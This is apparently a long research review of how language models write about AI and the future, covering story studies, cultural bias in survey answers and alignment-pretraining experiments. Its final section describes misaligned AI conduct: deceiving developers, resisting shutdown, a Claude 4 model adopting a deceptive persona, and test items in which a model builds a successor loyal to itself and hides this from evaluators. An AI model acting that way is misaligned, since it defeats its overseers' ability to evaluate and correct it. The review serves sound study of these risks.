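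In the reviews that Humanities published with the article (*Review Reports*, 2025), Peter Maber calls it sound and often insightful, but finds "quite a lot of speculation" in it and asks for more reflection on the use of Norwegian. His objection about speculation applies most clearly to the claims about training data, which no one outside the companies, including Refsum, can inspect.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

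In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) compared 118 participants from India and the United States on writing tasks about cultural topics, done with or without suggestions from an AI model. To illustrate the problem, they show a question about the writer's favourite celebrity with the answer "Sylvester Stallone".

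The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians', and they led the Indians to adopt Western styles, changing how they wrote as well as what they wrote about. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence of an effect on culture than a set of similar generated stories, because it also included writing that both groups did without suggestions. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training made the suggestions Western, or whether a writer's plots would change as readily as their style.

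Rettberg and Wigers had a similar experience when their journal put the paper through an AI editing tool. It Americanised their spelling and changed a scholar's name from Rafael Pérez y Pérez to "Rafael Pérez and Pérez".

### Tradition instead of progress

In these stories, technology is more often a nuisance or a memory than the thing that saves a small town. In the stories for Ghana, phones distract young people. The most prominent technology in the American stories is the train, which either stopped running long ago or takes people away to the city. In a rare exception, the main character restores the station and runs an old steam train again.

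Rettberg and Wigers connect the preference for stability with how language models work. They argue that a model is poor at depicting change because it learns which words occur together but not what causes what. This explanation is too broad, because it would also apply to GPT-4, which learned by predicting words but wrote stories for Beguš about artificial humans who became symbols of social progress.

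The theme more likely comes from the subject of the request, since a nationality suggests heritage and an artificial human suggests invention. Both sets of stories do end mildly, usually with the town at peace with its past or the public at peace with the machine.

Other evidence points away from a general preference for tradition. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, people wrote stories with different amounts of help from AI. When the AI did more of the creative work, science fiction, fantasy and crime were more common and stories based on personal experience were less common. But genre is only a rough guide to a story's attitude to progress, because science fiction can be nostalgic.

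### Who gets a future in South African stories

Within a single country, the characters who look to the future may differ systematically from those who don't. In a 2026 article for Daily Maverick, a South African news site, the education researchers Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma describe submitting 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They used 12 names that suggested different races, ethnic groups and genders. They also used two openings, in which the character either got out of bed or collected a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification.

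Male characters mostly made plans, while female characters had feelings and obligations to others. Schalk leaves with his certificate and a timetable that runs from a barbecue that night to joining the engineering society in February. Nompilo feels "a familiar weight in her chest" and has no career plans. In stories about Black characters, the father was often dead or missing.

McKenna and Tshuma attribute the pattern to training on mostly English-language text from richer countries, but they name no published study behind the article and give no counts. Their examples are also hard to compare because they come from different chatbots. Schalk's story came from ChatGPT and Nompilo's from Grok, and a second contrast, between Jacobus and Jean, also compares ChatGPT with Grok. Some of the difference could therefore come from the choice of chatbot, although McKenna and Tshuma say the pattern held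 on all four platforms.

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues studied a related question for the United States in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*. They collected 500,000 short texts from five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and inferred the characters' race from their names. Some prompts paired a powerful character with a dependent one, such as a star student who helps a struggling classmate. For each group, they divided its share of the dependent roles by its share of the powerful ones, so a ratio above 1 means the group appeared more often in dependent roles than in powerful ones.

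In stories about work, the typical ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for white men. In stories about school, however, female characters were generally more likely to be the star student. This only partly supports McKenna and Tshuma, and excelling at school is different from having plans for the next year.

McKenna also submitted her own name. ChatGPT put her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, with a recurring dream about a mysterious man and a text message about a secret meeting. When she repeated the prompt while logged in to her account, ChatGPT wrote about a South African education researcher in the town of Makhanda who was drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar.

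## The futures models write in science fiction

In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) had four models from 2024 write about 250 science fiction stories each. The prompt specified ten chapters and 19 characters but did not mention AI, a country, or how the story should end. Each model outlined every chapter and character in one sentence each, then wrote 800 words per chapter.

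In "The Astral Resonance", GPT-4o added an apparent rogue AI unasked, along with a captain named Elara Cassiopeia, whose first name models are known to overuse. The captain takes her spaceship to a barren planet called Elysium, where a lost civilisation has left a warning. The crew go through a portal to another dimension, and the apparent AI, Aether, awakens, promising knowledge but bringing danger. The last chapter, "The Final Sacrifice", follows "The Battle for Control" and opens with the portal secure and glowing serenely.

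### Who gets along with whom

Nonaka and Perry turned each story into a character network, a diagram in which characters are points and lines link those who appear together. A program finds the names and merges variants such as "Holmes" and "Sherlock Holmes". It then cuts the story into about a hundred short passages and links any two characters whose names occur in the same passage. A second program rates the wording of each passage as positive or negative. A link counts as +1 if the two characters' shared passages are positive on average, and −1 if they are negative.

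The density of a network is the share of possible pairs that have a link. With m links among n characters, it is 2m / (n(n − 1)). A story with 19 characters has 171 possible pairs, so a density of 0.37 would mean about 64 of those pairs meet at some point. The clustering coefficient measures how often two characters who are both linked to a third are also linked to each other. Nonaka and Perry calculated it separately for positive and negative links.

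For comparison, they used 168 science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. The percentages in the table are calculated from their average link scores.

| | Positive links (%) | Density | Clustering, positive links | Clustering, negative links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
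| Human writers | 47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

In the models' stories, a close group of characters shares one pleasant scene after another, and the negative links between characters are scattered. In the human stories, negative links cluster more than positive ones, as one would expect when several characters are involved in the same conflict. The human stories also vary much more in how positive they are.

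The share of positive links is the most informative of these results. The density measured for the models is probably too high, because models tend to write "Mike said" where a person would write "he said", and the program recognises only names. Positive links cluster partly because there are more of them.

Even the positive links need careful reading, because the program rates the passage and not the relationship. Two friends escaping from a burning ship may get a negative link, and two enemies exchanging compliments at a banquet may get a positive one. The program also averages the score over the whole story, so it is a poor guide to the ending, and the program treats an AI like any other character.

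The choice of human stories is a bigger problem. Nonaka and Perry give no dates for them, but they come from Project Gutenberg, so most are probably many decades old. A writer for a pulp magazine in 1950 had different editors and readers from a writer today. The comparison therefore mixes the difference between people and models with the difference between old and new fiction. Recent human science fiction might be closer to the models' stories or further from them.

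### Morals and tied-up ends

Two studies from 2026 used other human stories, but most of their results concern fiction in general. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started from 10,272 short stories in published anthologies. A model derived a writing prompt from each story, and five others each wrote a new story from that prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the collection has 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

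Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 multiple-choice questions about each story, such as whether the narrator comments on the story's theme. On a sample of 12 stories, its answers agreed with those of two human readers at least as well as the readers agreed with each other.

| Feature | Human stories | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme (%) | 52 | 77 |
| Characters debate philosophy (%) | 34 | 59 |
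| No subplots (%) | 57 | 79 |
| Main character's choices decide the outcome (%) | 46 | 69 |
| Resolution through inner understanding (%) | 27 | 47 |
| Main character morally ambivalent (%) | 59 | 38 |
| How openly the story states its moral (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Unbroken chain of cause and effect (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The models explain their themes more than people do and keep to a single plot, though the difference in how they handle cause and effect is modest. All of these features are among the 30 that Russell and colleagues chose because they separate people from models most reliably, so the remaining questions show smaller or less consistent differences. The prompts may also have encouraged some of the moralising. They were meant to preserve each story's thematic direction, so they often gave the models the theme in advance, and a writer who has been told the theme is more likely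 to spell it out.

Russell and colleagues consider science fiction only in a check on topics. A classifier that used these features, and no information about style, could tell human stories from generated ones about as well in science fiction as in five other genres. This suggests that models' science fiction has a recognisable structure too, but the researchers don't report how often it moralises or how it ends.

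In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied main characters in 200 recent Reddit stories, 50 in each of four genres, and in 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from prompts based on them. The models were older or smaller than those in StoryScope, and included GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama. One of the Llama models then labelled each main character on eight pairs of opposite traits. For example, a character is "closed" if the story settles all questions about them, and "open" if it leaves some unanswered.

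Most main characters in the human stories were open, while most in the generated stories were closed. In generated science fiction and fantasy, which Brei and colleagues treat as one genre, 59 per cent were closed. They regard this as low, since almost half of the stories leave questions unresolved. But the classifier that labelled the characters is unreliable. In a test on 100 stories, it called 25 per cent of the characters closed, while human readers called 41 per cent closed. The true share in science fiction and fantasy may therefore be higher.

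The evidence on stock characters is weaker still. Brei and colleagues report that models write stylised characters, such as the wise old man or the innocent girl, more often than humans do, and that these were most common in science fiction and fantasy. However, a summary in the same paper reports the opposite, that characters were mostly stylised in the human stories and mostly natural in the models'. The classifier's choice between stylised and natural also differed from the human label in 30 per cent of the test stories. StoryScope better supports the idea that models tend to write simple heroes, because it found that the models' main characters were less often morally ambivalent, though a clear-cut hero is not necessarily a stereotype.

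The human stories used for comparison in these three studies have different weaknesses. Those from Project Gutenberg are old, those from Reddit are by amateurs, and the anthologies mix living writers with Poe and Dickens. Since models' stories looked more harmonious or more neatly finished in all three studies, the age of the Gutenberg stories is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Still, a tidy ending isn't necessarily a happy one, since a story can resolve every plotline by killing the whole crew. Gemini 3 Flash had the tidiest endings of the five models in StoryScope and also the bleakest settings, with 88 per cent tagged as bleak and oppressive. The best evidence that models tend to write happy endings comes from earlier studies, cited by Nonaka and Perry, in which human readers judged models' plots to be unusually positive. Those studies weren't specifically about AI or the future.

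### What students in Budapest could imagine

People can find it hard to picture a good future with AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students were aged 19 to 23 and studied subjects outside science and technology. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, 50 to 100 years ahead, regardless of how likely each was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. Keeping these questions separate matters because someone may describe a robot war vividly without believing in it. Vicsek and Pinter then grouped the answers by theme and compared what students said was easy to imagine with how fully they described it.

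For the negative future, students readily described wars with robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do, which are close to the fears that Cave and Dihal found in fiction. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one simply answered "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked, and so did seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

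The positive futures were mostly short and vague. Students described better healthcare or robots that would cook and clean, and only a few mentioned a hopeful work of science fiction. More than half found the negative future easier to talk about. Some found the positive one easier, partly because it was the future they wanted. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of stories about good futures, since most students did not expect the dark ones to come true. The second group relied less on films and more on their own experience with AI, but their good futures still looked much like the present.

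Sixty students in one city don't represent people in general, and the link to films is based on what they mentioned and how they explained it. The study does show that Hollywood's AI stories reach well beyond the English-speaking world, because none of the students mentioned any Hungarian science fiction. A model trained only on Hungarian text would probably also learn about the Terminator.

Models may have a similar gap, even though their stories are cheerful. In StoryScope, nearly half of the models' stories ended with a character coming to understand or accept something. An author can write such an ending without working out how a good society with AI would function. GPT-4's stories for Beguš are vague in the same way. A fairer comparison would be to ask a model the students' two questions and see which future it describes in more detail.

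### Dark films and hopeful stories

Much of the best-known fiction about AI is frightening. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI "had a Terminator in it". Models trained on text about these films still wrote the approving endings that Beguš found and the friendly crews that Nonaka and Perry found.

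The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The famous works may not be typical of the fiction in a training corpus, which also contains a lot of fan fiction and self-published romance. And frightening films can end well, as *Terminator 2* does. A model that copied this pattern would write stories in which an AI goes rogue but everybody is rescued, much as GPT-4o seems to have done in "The Astral Resonance". But this doesn't explain why models would write that ending rather than the others in their training data.

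Post-training may reward reassuring writing. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that training on human ratings favours whatever pleases the most people. By kitsch they mean competent, conventional work that appeals to emotions almost everyone shares. One of their examples is a prize-winning story by a human writer in which a drunk father stands in a playground and screams his missing child's name while other parents gather up their children. Given only a one-sentence premise taken from this story, GPT-4o wrote about a grieving father with a bottle of whiskey who, at the end, hopes to honour the child's memory by changing himself.

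In their main experiment, 101 people compared human and GPT-4o versions of ten such stories and picked GPT-4o's as kitschier 59.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 85.1 per cent among those who understood kitsch as emotionally charged writing and 31.8 per cent among those who took it to mean bad art. Participants generally enjoyed the GPT-4o stories more, so reassuring stories could do well with human raters, which this explanation depends on. But Klinge and colleagues did not test whether human ratings caused the kitsch, and they think pretraining contributes too.

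Sharpening alone can't produce cheerful endings from a mostly dark corpus, because it only enlarges the majority. To reverse the majority, training has to reward peaceful endings as such. Take the earlier corpus with 60 violent and 40 peaceful endings, and suppose that the reward for a peaceful ending is higher by δ. With γ and β as before, the ratio of peaceful to violent endings after training is then

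peaceful / violent = (0.4 / 0.6)^γ × e^(δ/β)

For 90 per cent of the stories to end in peace, δ has to be about 2.6β without sharpening (γ = 1) and about 3.0β with γ = 2, because sharpening makes peaceful endings less likely. If this explanation is right, a base model should write dark endings about as often as comparable stories in its corpus, and the assistant built from it should write far fewer.

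The cheerfulness may instead come from the web. Companies and investors have an interest in presenting technology as a solution, and their product pages, announcements and blogs may contain more text than robot stories do. In that case, the base model should already write cheerful futures, and post-training should change little. The students in Budapest are a partial parallel, since they based their good futures largely on news, online videos and products such as robot vacuum cleaners.

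This explanation fits essays about the future better than stories. A base model given the opening of a novel predicts what usually follows in novels, and advertising should have little influence on that. The explanation also assumes that web text about AI is more promotional than alarming, though the press has long published frightening reports about AI.

The prompts may also be responsible. Beguš's prompts included a love affair, which invites a romance with a happy ending. If the prompts are the main cause, the base model and the assistant should both write cheerful stories in response to them and darker ones when the love affair is left out.

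Nonaka and Perry's results suggest that prompts are not the whole cause, because their prompt mentioned neither love nor hope. It did ask for 19 characters, though, which may have suggested a loyal crew. StoryScope is better evidence because each generated story had the same premise as a human one, and the models still resolved their stories through acceptance more often than the human writers did. Wording makes some difference. Scientific American describes a study by Catherine Clarke and Murray Shanahan in which crude prompts led to flat stories and more refined prompts led to more literary prose.

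Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving a base model and the assistant trained from it the same story openings and comparing the endings. Openings would work better than instructions, because a base model may treat an instruction as the start of a web page about writing exercises. None of the three story studies makes this comparison. Karouzos and colleagues gave the OLMo 3 base model and its assistants the same creative-writing prompts, but their results concern variety and quality.

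For now, post-training seems the most likely source of the uplifting endings, because it would explain why the stories have bleak premises but gentle resolutions. The prompts probably added to the effect in Beguš's stories. But without results from base models, it remains possible that the models learned happy endings from the popular fiction in their training data.

### Chinese and American models

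None of the three story studies sorted the generated futures by cultural tradition or compared prompts in different languages. StoryScope does include models from both Chinese companies (DeepSeek and Kimi) and American ones (Claude, GPT and Gemini).

Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the author of a story from its narrative features, and it most often confused Gemini and DeepSeek. Of the 1,377 stories by each, it attributed 222 of one model's to the other and 207 the other way round. Kimi also resembled these two, while Claude and GPT were the easiest models to recognise. By this measure, all five models were closer to each other than to the human writers, and they did not split into American and Chinese groups.

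This is only weak evidence that a developer's country makes no difference. The features describe how a story is built, so a Chinese and an American vision of the year 2100 could get the same scores. The prompts also fixed the main characters and the setting. A test of whether DeepSeek and GPT imagine different futures would have to let them choose both, and prompt them in Chinese as well as in English.

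## Models' opinions compared with national surveys

The American and Chinese models in StoryScope built their stories in similar ways, but the comparison did not cover their values. Opinion surveys allow a more direct test of values, because thousands of people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions. Researchers ask a model these questions and find which country's respondents its answers most resemble. Most of the questions concern religion, family and politics, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models depict AI.

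### From a questionnaire to the nearest country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested a model made by Anthropic on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions they collected from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, they scored how closely the probabilities the model assigned to the answers matched the shares of each country's respondents who had chosen them. They then averaged each country's scores over all the questions. The model's answers most resemble those of the country with the highest average.

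One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.7 per cent of Turks and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose it. Americans were the closest of the three groups to the model but still differed from it by about 40 points, so a model can resemble one country more than any other and still differ from it a lot.

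Companies often keep their models' answer probabilities private, so researchers either ask a model the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option. These methods can give very different results, because a model asked the same question repeatedly may give its most likely answer every time.

### The early results

By default, the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Either pretraining or post-training could have caused this, because the pretraining text was mostly English and most of the human feedback used in post-training came from North Americans.

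When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model's answers moved towards those of Russians but sometimes exaggerated them. About 31 per cent of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1 per cent call it acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model assigned 73.9 per cent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 per cent to "acceptable". Even when the questions were translated into Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

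In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories on only ten questions. The answers determine a country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of the world's values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. All five models leaned towards self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

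Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person born and living in a given country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between its answers and those of the country's real respondents from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. Tao and colleagues suggest that the default lean could come from the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American developers.

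### Chinese models and newer American ones

The developers' nationality does not seem to be the main cause of models' cultural lean. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire on morality and 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Every model they could score answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 questions, this lean was about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models than in the American ones, and on the morality questionnaire the two groups did not detectably differ. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was from China, reduced the lean only slightly.

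The comparison included only two countries, so a model that resembles Americans might resemble Swedes or Brazilians even more. Answers to the morality questionnaire are also a poor guide to nationality. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models' answers were closer to the Americans' by a much wider margin.

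Haslett and colleagues suspect that both training text and post-training contribute to the Western lean in models' survey answers. Developers train assistants to be harmless, which may explain why the models, like the American respondents, rated statements about caring for others highly, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American models. If post-training is the main cause, the lean is weak evidence about the cultural make-up of the pretraining corpus.

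Other studies find more variation. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Two DeepSeek models and GPT-5 closely matched the United States, and neither prompts in Chinese nor instructions to answer as a Chinese person brought them close to China, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could match either country. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used debate statements instead of survey questions and found that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, closely matched Chinese values on every dimension. The two Qwen models that Haslett and colleagues tested leaned towards America, so the result for Qwen seems to depend on the method or the version.

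In the most recent test, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a whole population would answer, and placed the estimates on their own version of the map. When the prompt named one of 40 countries, the estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from that country's latest survey results, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 units when it named none. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of this map, so a model that always gave the global average would have done better than any of the four did by default.

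Naming the country removed 60 to 70 per cent of the distance, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o in the earlier test, although the two studies covered different countries and phrased the task differently. So newer models seem able to represent other countries much better than their defaults suggest. But they were least accurate for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, among others, and three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, especially the Chinese model, Qwen.

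### How much the format matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such scores measure a stable property of a model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the layout, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so a change of layout could matter more than a typical difference between countries.

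Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, in a study that forced the model to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues later also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared.

They also tested whether alignment on a few issues predicts alignment on others. When they grouped countries by only one or two of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is evidence against relying on short questionnaires in general.

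Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as the countries differed from each other, or about twice as much with optimised prompts. This comparison may exaggerate how badly the models did, because a country's figures average many people while a model picks one option per question. One person's answers would probably also be far from their country's average.

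Asking for a whole distribution, as Daryani and colleagues did, avoids that problem. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that rewording the prompt barely changed such estimates, with correlations above 0.96. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports a study in which answers to political questions could become statistically random after a correction for the position of the options. But it also cites researchers who think careful prompts, calibration and further training can bring models close to human groups. Khan and colleagues themselves say their results do not make these evaluations fundamentally invalid.

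Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models and 30 wordings in three tones. Two models refused to answer some questions, such as those on abortion, homosexuality and national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place them on the map. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all landed on the self-expression side under neutral wording. But changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, more than the distance between GPT-4o and Uruguay on the original map.

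In 42 per cent of model-question combinations, the noise from wording and chance exceeded the differences between models. This makes it hard to tell models apart, but it is not evidence against a shared lean. If all the models gave similar Western answers, the differences between them would be small, and even modest noise would exceed them. The surveys can therefore support the claim that most models' answers are closer to Finland's than to Jordan's, but they cannot show whether a particular model's answers are closer to those of Finland or the Netherlands.

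### What people want from AI

People can be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In a survey of 2,002 British adults, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 per cent were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of language models and 70 per cent were concerned about the risks, so at least 47 per cent were both. A question that made people choose between excitement and concern would hide this overlap.

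Attitudes also differ between people who work on AI and the public. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew survey, the figures were 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public. If people who work on AI write a large share of the text about it, a model could pick up a hopeful view from their profession rather than from a country.

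In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about a future AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and then described the ideal version by choosing between nine pairs of statements. In each pair, one statement gave the AI more power to influence people and its surroundings. The table shows how many chose that statement for six of the pairs, calculated from the average scores.

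| The ideal AI... | European Americans (%) | African Americans (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| has autonomy | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| takes part in social situations | 20 | 35 | 66 |
| maintains a personal connection with people | 21 | 36 | 66 |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17 | 31 | 59 |
| interacts with people on its own terms | 20 | 20 | 52 |

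The Chinese participants also considered it less important to control AI than the European Americans did, by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and more important to feel connected to it, by 1.20 points. Ge and colleagues argue that this is because European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the environment and acting on it, while Chinese people tend to see the two as connected, so an AI that influences people seems less out of place to them.

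This is some evidence that the opposition between master and servant appeals more to some cultures than to others, though Ge and colleagues call it preliminary. The participants came from online survey platforms, and the Chinese group was younger and more often male than the European American one. African Americans' answers mostly fell between those of the other two groups, so a model that matched "American" opinion on AI could still poorly match the views of many Americans.

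### Putting the same questions to models

No published study seems to compare models' answers to questions like these with those of different national or cultural groups. The closest, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), tested whether models favour AI when giving advice. Most of the models' lists of suggested investments, studies, careers and startups included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent. But these results don't show whether a model describes the ideal AI as a tool or as a companion, because it could recommend a career in AI either way.

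The nine pairs of statements from Ge and colleagues would suit a direct comparison between models and people, since the survey and its data are public. Researchers could give models the same scenarios in English and Chinese, reverse the order of the statements, and include or omit a neutral option. They could ask each model for its own choice and, separately, how it thinks each of the three groups would choose. If models' Western lean extends to their views of AI, they should choose autonomy and feelings about as rarely as the European Americans did.

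However, the assistant answering these questions is itself an AI, and its developers may have trained it to deny having feelings or to support human control. It could therefore match the European Americans for reasons unrelated to culture. This training would have less effect on the estimates for named groups. It would also have less effect on the answers of base models, if researchers could get them to answer in the required format.

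### Why a survey answer and a story may disagree

A model answering a questionnaire is asked for the assistant character's opinion, while a model writing fiction is asked to write other characters. People also separate their opinions from their fiction. A novelist who trusts AI may write about an AI revolt because it makes a better plot, and the students in Budapest described robot wars that most of them did not expect to happen.

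The assistant can also avoid giving an opinion in ways that it can't when writing a story. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model about sex outside marriage, it replied that as an AI it had no personal beliefs. GPT-4o chose the neutral option whenever Khan and colleagues offered one. A story about a machine that wants its freedom usually has to show whether the machine gets it, so writing one is more like answering on the scale without a neutral option.

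Nearly all the stories GPT-4 wrote for Beguš present a romance with an artificial human favourably, but only 24 per cent of the European Americans in Ge and colleagues' study wanted an AI with feelings. On this one item, the stories are closer to the Chinese participants' preferences. However, Beguš's prompt supplied the romance, so the stories don't show that GPT-4 has a Chinese view of AI.

GPT-4o mini's survey answers and stories both appear traditional, but they cover different subjects. Nguyen and Ahmad placed the model on the traditional side of the map under neutral wording, which reflects answers about matters such as God, national pride and respect for authority. The stories it wrote for Rettberg and Wigers celebrate heritage, but they are about village festivals.

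Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use, and they call for tests on longer texts. Researchers could, for example, have a model answer the nine pairs and also write stories based on the same scenarios. Readers could then record whether the AI in each story has feelings, acts autonomously or needs care. If the answers predicted what readers found, researchers could use the questionnaire in place of much of the reading. Otherwise, they would learn little from even a reliable survey score about the AI characters a model writes by default.

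## Experiments that changed what models read about AI

Surveys and story counts describe finished models. To find out whether the text about AI in a training corpus affects how a model behaves, researchers have to change that text, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained without the change. Two groups published such experiments in 2026. Both groups studied how the assistant character acts in a dilemma, so their results offer little direct evidence about the AI characters that models write in fiction.

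This work is based on the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If the AIs in the training data often behave like this, a model that has learned to predict what an AI does next may do the same when a prompt tells it that it is an AI.

Earlier work had given small hints that this could happen. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also noticed that a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of the company's research on deception. The text did not come from fiction in either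 case.

### One corpus in four versions

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models that differ mainly in what they read about AI. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Each learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English web text, and then from another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The four versions of the corpus were:

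- **Unfiltered:** the text about AI stayed in.
- **Filtered:** a list of terms picked out documents about AI, 9.3 per cent of the web text and 7.9 per cent of the later documents. Repeats of other documents replaced them, so the total amount of text stayed the same.
- **Bad examples added:** the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- **Good examples added:** the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

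Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, nearly 15 million in all. They include science fiction passages, film summaries, and texts written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts or textbook chapters. In the documents where the AI behaves well, it often considers the misaligned action before rejecting it.

Training one model cost roughly $35,000, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to train each version several times. Their error margins therefore account for variation in the test's wording but not for variation between training runs. The models are also weak by current standards, with scores often close to those of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

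### A choice between two actions

The test consists of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' official specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses the misaligned action.

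Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The question about the successor is based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. In each question, the misaligned action offers an obvious benefit, such as more resources or continued existence. Small models tend to favour an option because of its position, so Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and in four layouts.

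Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 were based on blogs, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*. The synthetic documents were generated from these questions, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These held-out questions test whether a model has learned something general about AIs or only what to do in particular scenarios.

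The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The "assistant" columns show the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. For the last two rows, pretraining included about a tenth as many synthetic documents, all in an extra billion tokens at the end.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, matched questions | Assistant, held-out questions |
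|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Bad examples at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
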